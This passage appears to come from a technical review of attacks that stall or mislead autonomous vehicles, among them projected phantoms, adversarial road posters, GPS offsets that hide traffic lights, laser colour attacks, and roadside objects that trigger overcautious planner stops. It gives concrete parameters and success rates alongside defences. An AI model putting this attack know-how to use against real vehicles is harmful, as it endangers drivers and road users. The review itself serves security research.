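The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which could not have detected a solid pedestrian because none was there. Nassi and colleagues believe the car braked because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which detection by the camera alone is enough to trigger braking. They could not confirm this without access to Tesla's code, but such cautious sensor fusion would help a stalling attack.

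These tests show little about how long a phantom could stall a car. Nassi and colleagues showed phantoms only briefly so that a human driver would not notice them. A driverless car has no driver to notice, so an attacker could leave the image up for longer. The length of the stop would also depend on the image, because a car may drive on after stopping for a stop sign, whereas a pedestrian or a parked car in the lane blocks the way until it disappears.

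Projectors also work poorly in daylight. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes a lasting alternative, hiding a phantom road sign in a printed advertisement. The stated dangers are sudden braking and swerving, though, and a sign that a car obeys once is a poor way to keep the car in place.

### Checking whether an object fits its surroundings

Nassi and colleagues attribute the problem to training. Detectors are trained on pictures of real objects, which rarely include projections labelled as false, so they learn to match outlines and colours but not to check whether an object makes sense where it is.

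Their defence, GhostBusters, adds that judgement after the detector has reported a road sign. It uses four small neural networks:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself cut out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. A signpost is plausible, but the sky is not.
- The surface network looks for textures that a real sign would not have, such as bricks or leaves.
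- The light network checks the brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network uses the way parts of the image shift between frames as the car moves. A flat projection shifts as a single surface.

A fifth network combines their results. *Phantom of the ADAS* reports that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms without rejecting any real signs in the test data. A single network trained for the same task caught 97.6%. The combination also resisted eight existing methods for misleading neural networks better than any of its member networks did.

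The result is weaker evidence about stalling attacks, because Nassi and colleagues trained and tested GhostBusters on road signs at night, not on the pedestrians and vehicles that would block a lane. The depth network also needs the car to be moving. The view from a car waiting at a junction, where a stall is easiest to cause, barely shifts, so the check loses one of its four sources of evidence.

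### Paintings and posters on the road

In *PHANTOM*, Shuvo and Hossain (2025) replace the projector with an image that stays in place. Using a technique from 3D street art, they stretch a picture of a car across the road surface so that it looks upright from the height and distance of an approaching camera. They argue that it looks like an ordinary road marking from other positions. They optimised the picture on one detector and tested it on four others as a black-box attack.

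All the tests were simulated. The painting began to work when the car was within about 10 metres, and by 7 metres three of the four detectors reported a car in every frame. The fourth, RetinaNet, did not do so until 6 metres. Rain and darkness reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Shuvo and Hossain want to cause emergency braking, and the painting's short range suits that aim better than it suits stalling a car. A car travelling at 48 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop, even when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the car first detects the painting at 8 metres, it will roll onto the painting and the illusion will vanish. Only a slow car, or one already waiting, would be stopped in front of it. The network disruption they report consists of false emergency messages, not queues of cars. These messages increased by 68–89% the worst-case age of the safety information that vehicles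 exchange by radio.

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes posters that are harder for people to notice. They measure two by four metres and look like patches of road, but contain patterns that a camera-based 3D detector registers as a vehicle. One neural network generates the posters, and a second compares them with more than 2,000 photographs of real road surfaces and penalises those that look unnatural. Another step adapts a poster to a particular scene. This is a white-box method because it uses the detector's own loss function to improve the poster.

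They made 2,000 attempts on each of six detectors, digitally adding posters to street images 7–10 metres away. In 37–63% of attempts, the detector reported an object within two metres of the poster's centre, compared with 1–2% without a poster. A picture of a real vehicle, laid flat on the road in the same way, succeeded in 6–45% of attempts.

The two-metre limit is generous, because an object two metres to the side may lie outside the car's lane. With a limit of half a metre, the posters succeeded in only 8–29% of attempts. Wang and colleagues also counted detections with a confidence as low as 0.1.

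Wang and colleagues point out that driving software would probably dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames as noise, so they optimised the posters for many positions. A waiting car is an easier target, because a poster that works in one frame would probably keep working in the next. Their main results concern detection in images, though they also report physical tests with printed posters. They did not show that a car would stop or stay stopped.

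A flat poster should not appear as an obstacle in a LiDAR scan, so cars that rely on cameras alone are most at risk. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) note in *PaniCar* that makers of semi-autonomous cars are moving towards cameras without radar or ultrasonic sensors. Their experiments found the opposite error, in which flashing emergency lights made detectors miss real cars. Tesla told them that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, does not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

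### Objects shaped to register as vehicles

Random timing and pulse fingerprints can protect against a laser that imitates LiDAR echoes, but not against a solid object, which produces genuine ones. The LiDAR measures the object correctly, but the detector misinterprets the resulting points. Researchers use a computer to search for a shape that causes this error, then 3D-print it.

Early work mostly used this method to hide things. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a printed object that Apollo's LiDAR perception failed to detect in any of 36 frames recorded from a moving car, although it detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18. The researchers optimised the object's shape over many positions and orientations so that it would work from more than one viewpoint. Another of their shapes registered as a pedestrian, which suggested that the same approach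 could also create false detections.

In 2021, Yang and colleagues made LiDAR perception systems detect roadside objects as vehicles. Their method needed the detector's confidence scores but not its internal parameters, and the physical demonstration used 3D-printed objects. Shen and colleagues classify this work as mobility denial.

A shaped object has an advantage over a laser or a radio transmitter in a stalling attack because it needs no power or tracking and stays in place until someone removes it. An object smaller than the vehicle it is mistaken for may also work from beside the lane, because a vehicle's bounding box is several metres long and could extend into the lane.

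The same difference in size is a weakness of the attack. A small object leaves most of a car-sized box empty, so CARLO should, in principle, reject the false vehicle. A camera would also show a strange object rather than a car.

Shaped objects are also hard to make work outside a simulation, and *AE-Morpher* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) says that deceiving LiDAR detectors in the physical world is still challenging. An attacker who is willing to leave something at the roadside may not need a special shape, since some planners stop for ordinary boxes and bins that the perception system has identified correctly.

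The last column of the table is a judgement based on how each method works, because the radar and camera experiments did not measure how long a stall lasted.

| Channel | Knowledge needed | Tested on a real car? | Could it hold a car for minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit radar echo | Radar type and waveform | Partly: real radar on a car, with its output passed to Apollo | Plausible while the signal continues, if other sensors do not overrule the radar |
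| Projected or displayed phantom | None of the software's inner workings | Yes, on a Tesla with driver assistance | Uncertain: the tests produced one slowdown and one stop |
| Painting on the road | None of the target detector's inner workings | No, simulation only | Possible only for a slow or waiting car |
| Road-like poster | The detector's inner workings | Physical tests, but no demonstrated stall | Possible for a waiting car that relies on cameras |
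| Shaped roadside object | The detector's confidence scores | Physical tests with 3D-printed objects | Plausible until someone removes the object, if the false vehicle blocks the lane |

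## Harmless roadside objects that make the planner call a lane blocked

Wan and colleagues searched open-source driving software for semantic denial of service, in which the planner overreacts to harmless objects. The attacker can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as a cardboard box on the verge, a parked bicycle or a car that obeys the traffic rules. A box in the middle of the lane does not count, because the planner should stop for it. The attacker also does nothing to the car itself, unlike the protesters who have put traffic cones on robotaxis' bonnets.

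### How an empty lane comes to count as blocked

The clearest example is the code that Apollo 5.0 uses to follow a lane. At each point along the road, the planner stores the left and right edges of the space it can drive in, which start at the lane lines. It adds a 0.4-metre safety buffer to the side of every static obstacle that faces the lane. If the buffer reaches into the lane, the planner moves the edge on that side inwards. It then compares the remaining width with the width of the car, which Apollo sets to 2.11 metres by default.

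City lanes can be as narrow as 2.7 metres. If a box stands just outside each line of such a lane, the calculation is

free width = 2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres

This is less than 2.11 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked. But the lane is empty, and the car would fit between the boxes with almost 30 centimetres to spare on each side. On a road with only one lane, the planner has no alternative, so the car stops permanently.

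The buffer applies only on a side with an obstacle, so a single box would leave 2.3 metres and the car would drive on. With these settings, objects outside the lines can block a lane only if it is narrower than 2.91 metres (the car plus two buffers). Apollo's flaw therefore affects narrow streets but not a typical highway lane of 3.6 metres.

Autoware, the other open-source system in the study, is much more vulnerable. Its planner draws a set of parallel paths and rejects any path on which the side of the car would come within 1.2 metres of an obstacle. If it rejects them all, the car stops. Wan and colleagues calculate that two objects can block a single-lane road up to 4.35 metres wide. Beside a 2.7-metre lane, the objects can stand more than 80 centimetres outside the lines, which would leave a car of Apollo's default width about 1.1 metres of clearance on each side.

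Apollo and Autoware share this flaw even though their code is quite different. Wan and colleagues think this supports their hypothesis that practical planners tend towards stopping, although two systems are a small sample.

### How PlanFuzz searches for overcautious decisions

Finding such flaws by reading the code would be slow, since Apollo uses more than a thousand lines of code to convert an object's position into its position relative to a lane. Wan and colleagues therefore built PlanFuzz, a fuzzer, which is a program that feeds another program many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Ordinary fuzzers look for crashes and similar software faults, so PlanFuzz needs a different definition of failure.

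That definition is the planning invariant. It consists of a driving situation, a set of conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should keep up as long as the conditions hold. For a single-lane road, it amounts to this:

if every object meets the conditions for its type, the planner does not stop

A static object meets its condition if every point of its outline is more than half a lane's width from the centre of the lane. A walking pedestrian's whole predicted path must stay off the lane, and the pedestrian must not be heading towards it. Another vehicle must either keep to a different lane or follow the driverless car at a safe distance and no faster than it. Wan and colleagues based these conditions on common driving norms, such as those in California's driver handbook, and wrote invariants for eight situations, including lane changes, junctions and parking.

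To generate objects that satisfy the conditions, PlanFuzz first places them at random, then moves any that break a condition to the nearest permitted position. Later in the search, if a change pushes a box over the lane line, PlanFuzz moves it to the far side of the road instead of putting it back, which keeps the layouts varied. PlanFuzz gives the planner the true type, size and position of every object, so perception errors cannot cause a stop.

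The search also needs a way to tell whether a new layout is closer to causing a false stop. The planner's output is little help because it hardly changes until it flips from "go" to "stop". PlanFuzz therefore uses the comparisons in the code that lead to the stop decision. In the lane example, one box leaves a free width of 2.3 metres, 0.19 metres more than the car needs. As a second box approaches the other line and its buffer enters the lane, this margin shrinks, even though the planner's output is still "go".

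PlanFuzz combines such differences into one number, the vulnerability distance:

distance = sum over critical checks of (steps × gap) + c × sum over other checks of (steps × gap)

Here "steps" is a check's distance from the stop command in the program's chain of decisions. The "gap" is 1 if the program never reached the check. Otherwise, it is the smallest difference between the two compared numbers, divided by the largest difference seen so far in the search and adjusted for how often the program took each branch. A check is critical if PlanFuzz can determine which outcome leads towards a stop. The constant c gives the other checks less weight.

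A genetic algorithm then keeps the layouts with the smallest distances, recombines and alters them, and tries again. Each run ends when PlanFuzz finds a flaw or when the best distance has not improved for 100 generations.

### Nine flaws in two systems

Wan and colleagues ran PlanFuzz on Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They recorded 40 drives in a simulator and used the input to each planning decision as a starting point, for a total of 28,789. PlanFuzz found nine flaws. Those in Apollo 5.0 were also present in 6.0, the newest version at the time. All these versions are now old, and the results do not describe current releases.

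| Situation | Software | Trigger | Effect | Mean time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | Apollo | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop | 165 s |
| Changing lane | Apollo | A car following behind | Lane change abandoned | 19 s |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | An object in front of that vehicle | Permanent stop | 16 s |
| Passing a stopped vehicle | Apollo | Static objects off the road | Permanent stop | 1 s |
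| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop | 47 s |
| Junction with traffic lights | Apollo | A pedestrian leaving the junction | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | 35 s |
| Junction with stop signs | Apollo | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | 45 s |
| Following a lane | Autoware | Static objects outside the lane | Permanent stop | 53 s |
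| Following a lane | Autoware | Vehicles in the neighbouring lanes | Emergency stop | 37 s |

Wan and colleagues count seven permanent stops, but one of them would be permanent only if the attacker used a succession of moving objects. The car makes that stop for a pedestrian who is leaving the junction, so one person could hold it only briefly.

Two of the flaws appear when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the car has to pass it on the wrong side of the road. Apollo first checks whether the vehicle is in a queue, which it should not overtake. To do this, Apollo only checks for something close in front of the vehicle. If a lorry stops to unload and there is a box close in front of it, Apollo treats the lorry as part of a queue and waits for it to move.

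The other flaw in this situation is probably a programming error. Before moving into the oncoming lane, Apollo estimates how much of the car's view each obstacle blocks. The code does not reset its measurements between obstacles, so it can treat two small boxes as one very wide obstacle.

The standing pedestrian is a less clear-cut case. Apollo stops before a crossing if someone is standing within a set distance of its path, even if that person is off the road. Many human drivers would slow down, but they would go once it was clear the person did not mean to cross. Apollo's rule has no such step, so the car waits as long as the person stands there.

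PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. Protobuf-mutator, a standard fuzzer without PlanFuzz's special features, found none of the nine flaws in ten 24-hour runs from each starting point. With either feature removed, PlanFuzz still found all nine, but more slowly. It took 208 seconds on average when it sampled layouts at random instead of using the vulnerability distance, and 165 seconds when it did not enforce the conditions on objects.

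The 46-second figure understates the total search time because, for this comparison, Wan and colleagues used only starting points from which PlanFuzz had already found a flaw, leaving out the time spent on the thousands of others. They checked every reported flaw by hand and found no false alarms. But the search can miss flaws, especially those that depend on a road layout absent from the 40 recordings.

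### From the planner's code to a stopped car

PlanFuzz tests only the planner. To see how the flaws would affect a whole driving system, Wan and colleagues reproduced three of them in a simulator that also ran perception, localization and control. They ran the simulations more than ten times.

In the first case, Autoware was following a single lane with cardboard boxes well outside the lines. The car braked as soon as it detected the boxes and stopped about 10 metres away. Wan and colleagues left the simulation running, but the car had not moved after about 30 minutes, and they confirmed from the code that it would never start again. *Demo*, a short workshop paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, describes the same flaw on a simulated highway off-ramp, where the sudden stop leads to a rear-end collision.

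The second case was a junction with stop signs on all four sides, where the vehicle that arrives first goes first. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that arrived earlier and waits for them to leave. It adds any bicycle that has a lane within five metres of it, which is more than the width of a highway lane, and does not check whether anyone is riding it. Bicycles parked off the road therefore counted as traffic waiting its turn, and the car stayed at the stop line of an empty junction. Apollo has a timeout for this situation, but it works only when a single vehicle or bicycle is left on the list, so two parked bicycles were enough to keep the car waiting.

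In the third case, a car following Apollo prevented it from changing lane. Apollo checks for nearby vehicles within 2.5 metres of the centre of the lane it is moving into. Half a lane is usually less than 2 metres wide, so the check reaches into the car's own lane. If the lanes are 3.55 metres wide and a car 2.11 metres wide follows in the middle of its lane, its near side is

3.55 − (2.11 / 2) = 2.495 metres

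from the centre of the target lane, which is just close enough to cancel the lane change. The simulated car missed its turn. In principle, a persistent follower could do this on every new route, but they would have to stay close behind the robotaxi for the whole trip. That makes it a much more laborious attack than leaving a box at the roadside.

Wan and colleagues also collected data with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ with a LiDAR. They marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park, put a cardboard box and a bin beside it, and drove along the lane. They then ran Autoware's perception and planning software on the recordings. The software detected both objects correctly, and the planner returned a stop decision in every frame.

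A person drove the car for safety reasons, so the planner's decisions had no effect on it. UC Irvine's announcement of the study (2022) describes the course as a test of how driverless cars react to roadside objects, which suggests a fuller test than the researchers ran. The recordings are good evidence that the planner still wrongly decides to stop when it receives noisy data from a real sensor, but the evidence that the stop lasts comes from the simulation and the code.

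### When the software mistakes a bin for a person

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the teams behind CARLO and the radar attack) also used ordinary roadside objects to disrupt Apollo, but the errors it found were in perception. Its black-box tool, TrashFuzz, arranges bins, benches, trees and similar objects in a simulator to find layouts that make the car break a traffic law.

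Every layout has to be one a city might permit. Sun and colleagues turned guidelines from Singapore's transport and parks authorities and from three waste companies into 12 rules. For example, a bin must not block the road and must be at least half a metre from other objects, and a tree must be at least three metres from a lamp post. Of 10,000 random layouts with one object, 56% satisfied all the rules the researchers checked, but with seven objects only 1.6% did.

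Like PlanFuzz, TrashFuzz uses a measure of progress, but it bases the measure on the car's behaviour. Sun and colleagues wrote China's traffic laws as formulas that score how far a drive was from breaking each law. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the car's top speed is 90, the score is 10, and a score of zero or less is a violation. TrashFuzz changes one object at a time, simulates each new layout, and continues from the change that affected the score most.

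Apollo 7.0 broke 15 of the 24 laws that the simulator could test, mostly by hesitating or failing to proceed. Its perception software mistook bins for pedestrians or bicycles and sometimes merged two neighbouring bins into one vehicle. In other layouts, the objects disrupted traffic light recognition, and the car could wait indefinitely at a light that was not red. The same kind of disruption could also make a red light register as green.

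Sun and colleagues split the laws into 82 specific ways of breaking them. On average, Apollo committed seven of these with no added objects, about 13 with one object and about 20 with seven objects. The objects clearly made its driving worse, but some of the 15 broken laws may reflect faults that Apollo shows without them.

Sun and colleagues attribute the traffic-light errors to an overloaded perception system. This explanation is less certain than the finding that bins are misidentified, because a simulation can also overload the computers that run it. They tried to rule this out by running Apollo and the simulator on separate machines and reproducing each problem at least three times, but they acknowledge that the test environment may still have had some effect. They also tested Autoware's perception software on various objects, and it mistook a bin, and sometimes a mailbox, for a pedestrian.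 They did not test how these errors would affect Autoware's driving.

The same bin at the kerb can therefore stop a car in two ways. In the study by Wan and colleagues, perception reports the bin in the right place, but the planner leaves too much room around it. In the study by Sun and colleagues, perception reports the bin as a person, and waiting is a sensible response to that report. Developers would have to correct the first error in the planner's rules and the second in the detector. The errors could also combine. If perception reports a bin beside a crossing as a standing pedestrian, a planner that waits indefinitely for pedestrians at the kerb will keep the car stopped for as long as the bin is reported that way.

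The planner may not be at fault when a car gives up a manoeuvre it could have completed. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes an attack that makes a driving system abandon an overtaking manoeuvre, much like Apollo's cancelled lane change. In this attack, the software misplaces the other vehicle by up to 1.16 metres, and the planner reacts to a vehicle that seems to be drifting into its path.

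### Repairing the planner

Of the nine planner flaws, only the mishandled view of the boxes looks like a simple bug that a patch could fix. Wan and colleagues trace the other eight to overcautious settings or rules. Shrinking the buffers could help, but the developers may have chosen those values to prevent collisions, and a less cautious car has its own risks.

Wan and colleagues suggest making the buffer depend on speed instead, since a slow car needs less clearance than a fast one. In the 2.7-metre lane, Apollo could pass between the boxes with a buffer of 29 centimetres. A car could keep the full 40 centimetres at normal speed, then slow down as it approached the boxes and drive through slowly. The rule would also help a car that had already stopped, because its required buffer would be smallest then.

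Deciding how small the buffer can safely become is difficult. Wan and colleagues point out that it would have to depend on the size of the car and the condition of the road as well as the speed, and they leave the design to future work. Speed-dependent buffers would also fix only the three flaws that come from fixed clearances in lane following. Apollo would still not recognise that a parked bicycle has no rider or that a lorry is unloading, because those flaws come from misjudging what other road users are about to do.

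Another suggestion is to detect suspicious placements, such as a pair of objects on opposite sides of a narrow lane. But Qi Alfred Chen, one of the researchers, says in the UC Irvine announcement that vehicles cannot tell objects left by accident from those left on purpose. Ordinary rubbish could form the same pattern. Even if the car detected a planted pair correctly, it would still have to judge whether it fits through the gap. A detector might be more useful to the operator than to the car, because the operator could send someone to clear the road or route other cars around it.

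### Do learned planners have the same weakness?

Apollo and Autoware used hand-written rules. In 2022, Wan and colleagues still described planners that learn from data as experimental. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls end-to-end systems, which learn to turn sensor data directly into a planned path, the dominant approach to autonomous driving. Such a planner has no line of code that sets a buffer to 0.4 metres, so the nine flaws cannot carry over in their original form. It may still have learned to be cautious around harmless objects, perhaps because human drivers in its training data often slowed down near similar ones.

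*Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports the most direct test. The researchers compared six learned driving systems and one rule-based one in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one series of tests, the car had to pass between two parked cars, and the gap shrank in 12 steps from 3.64 metres to nothing. The test car was 1.84 metres wide, and the researchers counted gaps of at least 2.3 metres as passable.

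TFv6, a learned system that uses a camera, LiDAR and radar, stopped in 8 of 24 runs with a passable gap. It was more likely to stop than go when the gap was narrower than about 2.82 metres, which leaves roughly half a metre on each side of the bodywork. That margin is similar to Apollo's old buffer, although nobody had programmed it in. The rule-based system needed a wider gap of about 3.14 metres.

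Two other learned systems, BridgeDrive and SimLingo, had the opposite fault. They drove on at every gap width, even when the parked cars closed the road completely, and BridgeDrive pushed one of the cars as far as 55 metres. An attacker could hardly stall either system with roadside boxes, but both are unsafe for public streets because they don't stop when the road is blocked.

Whether TFv6 refused to pass also depended on what the objects were. When street barriers and a vending machine formed the narrow passage, it never refused, even at 2.32 metres, though it scraped the barriers at the narrowest widths. With a vending machine and two bins beside an otherwise open road, it refused in 20 of 36 runs. It refused even in layouts where nothing reached into the lane, and it passed every time only when the objects stuck out furthest. Bulat and colleagues suggest that it was reacting to the cluttered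 scene as a whole. These roadside refusals are the closest match to the false stops that PlanFuzz found, but no single threshold explains them.

They also placed 14 objects half a metre into the lane, one at a time, with about eight metres of free road beside each. TFv6 did not pass in two of three runs with a vending machine and two of three with a plastic chair. It passed in every run with the other 12 objects, which included a cardboard box, a waste bin and a traffic cone. Three runs per object are too few to rank the objects reliably, but the box that stopped Autoware in 2022 did not stop TFv6.

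These results are limited as evidence about attacks. Bulat and colleagues varied the width of a gap or the position of an object in fixed steps, whereas PlanFuzz searches for the worst layout, so an attacker might find more effective layouts than those tested. The runs had a time limit, so a car that did not proceed might have done so eventually. The tests used research systems, not a robotaxi company's software.

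The faulty part of a learned system is also harder to identify. TFv6 goes from sensor data to a driving plan, so its refusals could come from what it detects or from how it responds. PlanT 2.0 allows a cleaner comparison because it receives a correct list of objects, as the planners did in PlanFuzz's tests. One of its three trained versions showed no overcaution in the test with parked cars. It drove through every passable gap between them without contact, but it also never stopped at a closed one.

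Guo and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a learned planner, on 81 moments from real drives. They removed detected objects from the planner's input one at a time and measured how much the planned path changed. On average, an object that could physically affect the car's path had 9.5 times as much influence as one that could not. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant object shifted the plan as much as a relevant one. The car did not act on these plans, so the study shows that harmless objects can change a learned planner's path, but not that they can stall the car.

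A learned planner's caution may depend partly on how its developers score it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, reports that the benchmark's metrics reward conservative driving and can rank a planner that merely avoids collisions above one that drives more like a person. Bulat and colleagues found that CARLA's usual score can instead rank a planner that crashes above one that stops. On the blocked gaps, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points for driving into the parked cars, while the systems that stopped every time averaged 37.8 to 40.6.

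Learned planners can also have trouble setting off again after a stop. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), on adapting published driving models to real vehicles, counts stalls as a separate type of failure, in which the car comes to rest after making less than half the progress of a human driver. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) gives one possible reason: the two camera frames its planner receives contain little evidence of when a stationary car should leave. Its developers added a separate decision layer, which releases the car when the vehicle in front departs and otherwise lets it creep forward a short way if the road is confirmed to be free. Such a layer could end some false stops, but it also brings back an explicit test of whether the road is free. If that test is too strict, a box at the roadside could again hold the car.

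## False red lights and traffic lights the car cannot find

A red light can keep a driverless car stopped on an empty road. LiDAR may show that a lane is empty when a camera falsely detects a parked car there, but only cameras can detect the colour of a traffic light. The car must also work out which light applies to its lane, usually from a map and its own position. An attacker can therefore keep the car stopped at a green light by changing the colour the camera records or by making the software look for the light in the wrong place.

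These attacks don't change how the traffic light switches. *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) examines the roadside equipment that controls the lights. An attacker who took over that equipment could show every driver a real red light, and a car that stopped for it would be behaving correctly.

### From the map to a colour

Tang, Shen and Chen (2021), in *Fooling Perception via Location*, describe how Apollo finds a traffic light. The software combines the light's three-dimensional position, stored in a map, with the car's own position to calculate where the light should appear in the camera image. Because neither the map nor the car's position is exact, the software draws a larger rectangle, called the region of interest, around that point.

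One neural network then finds the traffic lights inside the region. If it finds several, Apollo uses the one closest to the calculated point. A second network gives each light a score for red, yellow, green and black (off). Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Rolling Colors* that Apollo accepts the highest-scoring colour only if its score passes a threshold, and otherwise treats the light's state as uncertain.

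The region saves computing time and keeps the car from obeying a light meant for someone else. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) lists it as a common strategy, and notes that errors in the car's position make the calculated point inaccurate. Systems without a map can use simple rules, such as choosing the largest and highest light in view, but these often fail at complicated junctions.

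### How a false position hides a green light

Tang and colleagues realised that an attacker could make the car miss a traffic light without interfering with its cameras. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of origin, so a receiver can accept counterfeit ones and calculate a false position. If that position is several metres to one side of the true one, the region of interest moves sideways in the image and no longer contains the light.

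For a camera that faces straight ahead, the size of the shift is roughly

image shift = focal length × sideways offset / distance to the light

with the focal length measured in pixels. Suppose that the focal length is 2,000 pixels, the offset is 5 metres and the light is 26 metres away. The shift is then

2,000 × 5 / 26 ≈ 385 pixels

These numbers are illustrative, not Apollo's settings. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, the region would move by a fifth of the width. A lamp 20 centimetres across would be only about 15 pixels wide at that distance, so even a region much larger than the lamp could miss it.

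An error along the road matters much less than a sideways one. If the light hangs 3 metres to one side of the camera, it appears about 231 pixels from the centre of the image at 26 metres and 286 pixels at 21 metres, so a false position 5 metres too far forward would move the region only about 55 pixels sideways. Tang and colleagues therefore chose a sideways offset.

The researchers tested the attack on Apollo 5.0 in a simulator, on a two-lane road with several junctions. The first light was green and the next was red. Without interference, the car read the first light correctly and drove through. The attack code shifted the GPS readings as the car approached. With an offset of 5 metres, the region the car searched contained no traffic light, so the detector reported "unknown" and the planner stopped the car at the green light, with a success rate of 100%.

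Tang and colleagues ran each setting five times. An attack that worked 70% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six, so five successes do not show that the attack never fails. A high success rate is still plausible, because the planner can be expected to stop the car once the light has left the region.

Making the car run a red light took more precision than stalling it, because the region had to miss the red light in front but include the green one at the next junction. At an offset of 2 metres, the region still contained the red light. At 3 metres, the car ran the red light in every trial. Above 4.5 metres, both lights were outside the region and the car stopped. Any offset that leaves no light in the region is enough for a stalling attack.

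In the simulation, Apollo stopped because the map showed a traffic light ahead that the camera software could not find, much as a car might stop at lights left dark by a power cut. Shen and colleagues call the result a "permanent red light", although Apollo never detected a red light.

The difference affects how easily the car could notice the problem. Yan and colleagues note that a car can tell from its map when a light is missing. It could then record a fault or ask for help. A car that detects a false red light has no such warning, because waiting at a red light is normal. A smaller offset in Tang's method might also bring the next junction's red light into the region and make the car detect red, but that stop would end when the distant light changed.

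The main limitation is that the simulated car took its position from GPS alone. Apollo offers this mode for cars without LiDAR, but by default it combines GPS with LiDAR, as most driverless cars do. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which false GPS signals moved a combined position estimate by as much as 10 metres, twice the offset they needed, but they did not test that method with their own attack. They also changed the GPS data inside the software instead of transmitting a counterfeit signal, and assumed that an attacker following the car could completely control its calculated position.

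They counted any stop at the green light as a success, however brief. On a car that used only GPS, the region would probably stay in the wrong place for as long as the false signal continued, even through a whole green phase. This is much less certain with a combined estimate. A stationary car's LiDAR keeps measuring the same kerbs and walls, which should help the software reject a false position, unless the attacker also corrupts the LiDAR data, as in the D-SLAMSpoof attack.

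### A coloured stripe in the camera image

The attack in *Rolling Colors* leaves the region of interest in place and changes the colour inside it. Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image row by row. A laser pulse that reaches the camera while only some rows are recording leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. Yan and colleagues used red stripes to make green lights register as red, and green stripes to do the reverse.

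The stripe also had to leave the traffic light recognisable. The first network usually still found the light when the stripe covered all of it, including the housing, but often missed it when the stripe crossed only part of it, perhaps because the stripe broke up the light's outline.

In their first test, Yan and colleagues added simulated stripes to street photographs, using the most effective stripe for each light. The stripes made 34.4% of 250 green lights register as red, and 18.2% of 248 red lights register as green.

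They then tested the attack with real lasers on a rooftop, using a small traffic light, five cameras and two recognition systems. On the most vulnerable camera, whose sensor is thought to be the one in Tesla's cars, the attack made the systems read green as red 86.25% of the time and red as green 30% of the time. The paper gives averages of 45% and 21% across all five cameras. However, its results for the individual cameras and systems average about 54% for green to red, so the 45% figure may come from a different weighting or an error.

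Yan and colleagues counted the attack as a success only when it changed the colour the car detected. This understates the attack's potential to stall a car, because a car can also stop when it fails to detect a light. When Apollo processed images from the most vulnerable camera, it mistook 73% of green lights for red and missed another 22%. A planner that stopped in both cases would have driven on at no more than 5% of the green lights.

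The attack worked less well when the car was moving. Yan and colleagues first put the laser inside the car, so aiming was not a problem. The attack changed the colour over consecutive frames in 23 of 27 runs, but the longest unbroken change in either direction lasted only a little over a second.

In a more realistic test, a researcher aimed the laser by hand from the roadside, 40 to 80 metres away. Green registered as red in 9 of 50 runs (18%), and red as green in 16 of 38 (42.1%). Yan and colleagues attribute the lower overall success rate to unsteady aiming. They do not explain why red-to-green attacks succeeded more often than green-to-red ones, the opposite of the rooftop result.

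A second of false red can still be dangerous. When the researchers replayed their best results in a simulator, Apollo began to brake within half a second of the colour change, and in one case it stopped in the middle of the junction. But a car that is already waiting would lose only about a second before it detected green again. Yan and colleagues think a stripe drifting slowly through the image could cover the light for a few seconds, but they did not show that it could keep the light covered for a whole green phase.

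A waiting car would be easier to aim at, but the attacker would still have to match the laser pulses to the camera's timing. The attacker also cannot see the camera's image, so it is hard to know whether the stripe covers the traffic light.

Yan and colleagues propose changing the shutter to record the rows in random order. In their simulation, this scattered the stripe across the image. Another option is to start each image at a random row, which makes the stripe jump from frame to frame. Like random timing in LiDAR, both measures remove a pattern that the attacker needs to predict. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) studies pulsed-light attacks on cameras that combine several exposures into one image.

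### Making an unlit lamp glow

A traffic light is an easier target than a car's camera because it does not move. Bhupathiraju, Sugawara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Traffic Light Recognition Systems to Laser Illumination Attacks*, aimed lasers at a traffic light with incandescent bulbs. Laser light that enters through the coloured lens scatters off the reflector behind the bulb, and the lens glows as if the bulb were on. The attacker does not need to follow the car or match its camera's timing.

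The researchers tested recognition models from Apollo and Autoware, and a third they had trained on LISA, a collection of US traffic light images. Visible lasers could make all three models classify a green light as some form of red. Infrared lasers had the same effect on Autoware's model and the LISA model, but not on Apollo's. Autoware's outputs combined red with a direction, so whether the car stopped might depend on which way it was going.

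Infrared light also made Apollo and the LISA model identify a red light as green, and a visible laser did the same to Apollo. In the main comparison, Autoware still identified the light as some form of red.

For the moving test, Bhupathiraju and colleagues used infrared light and tested only the LISA model. They moved a camera towards the traffic light indoors, from 20 metres to 5 metres away, at about 2.6 km/h. The model classified the green light as red in 100% of frames, and the red light as green in 86%. At that speed, the approach takes about 21 seconds, so the false red lasted about as long as a short green phase. The test is therefore the best physical evidence that an attack on colour could hold a waiting car until the light really turns red.

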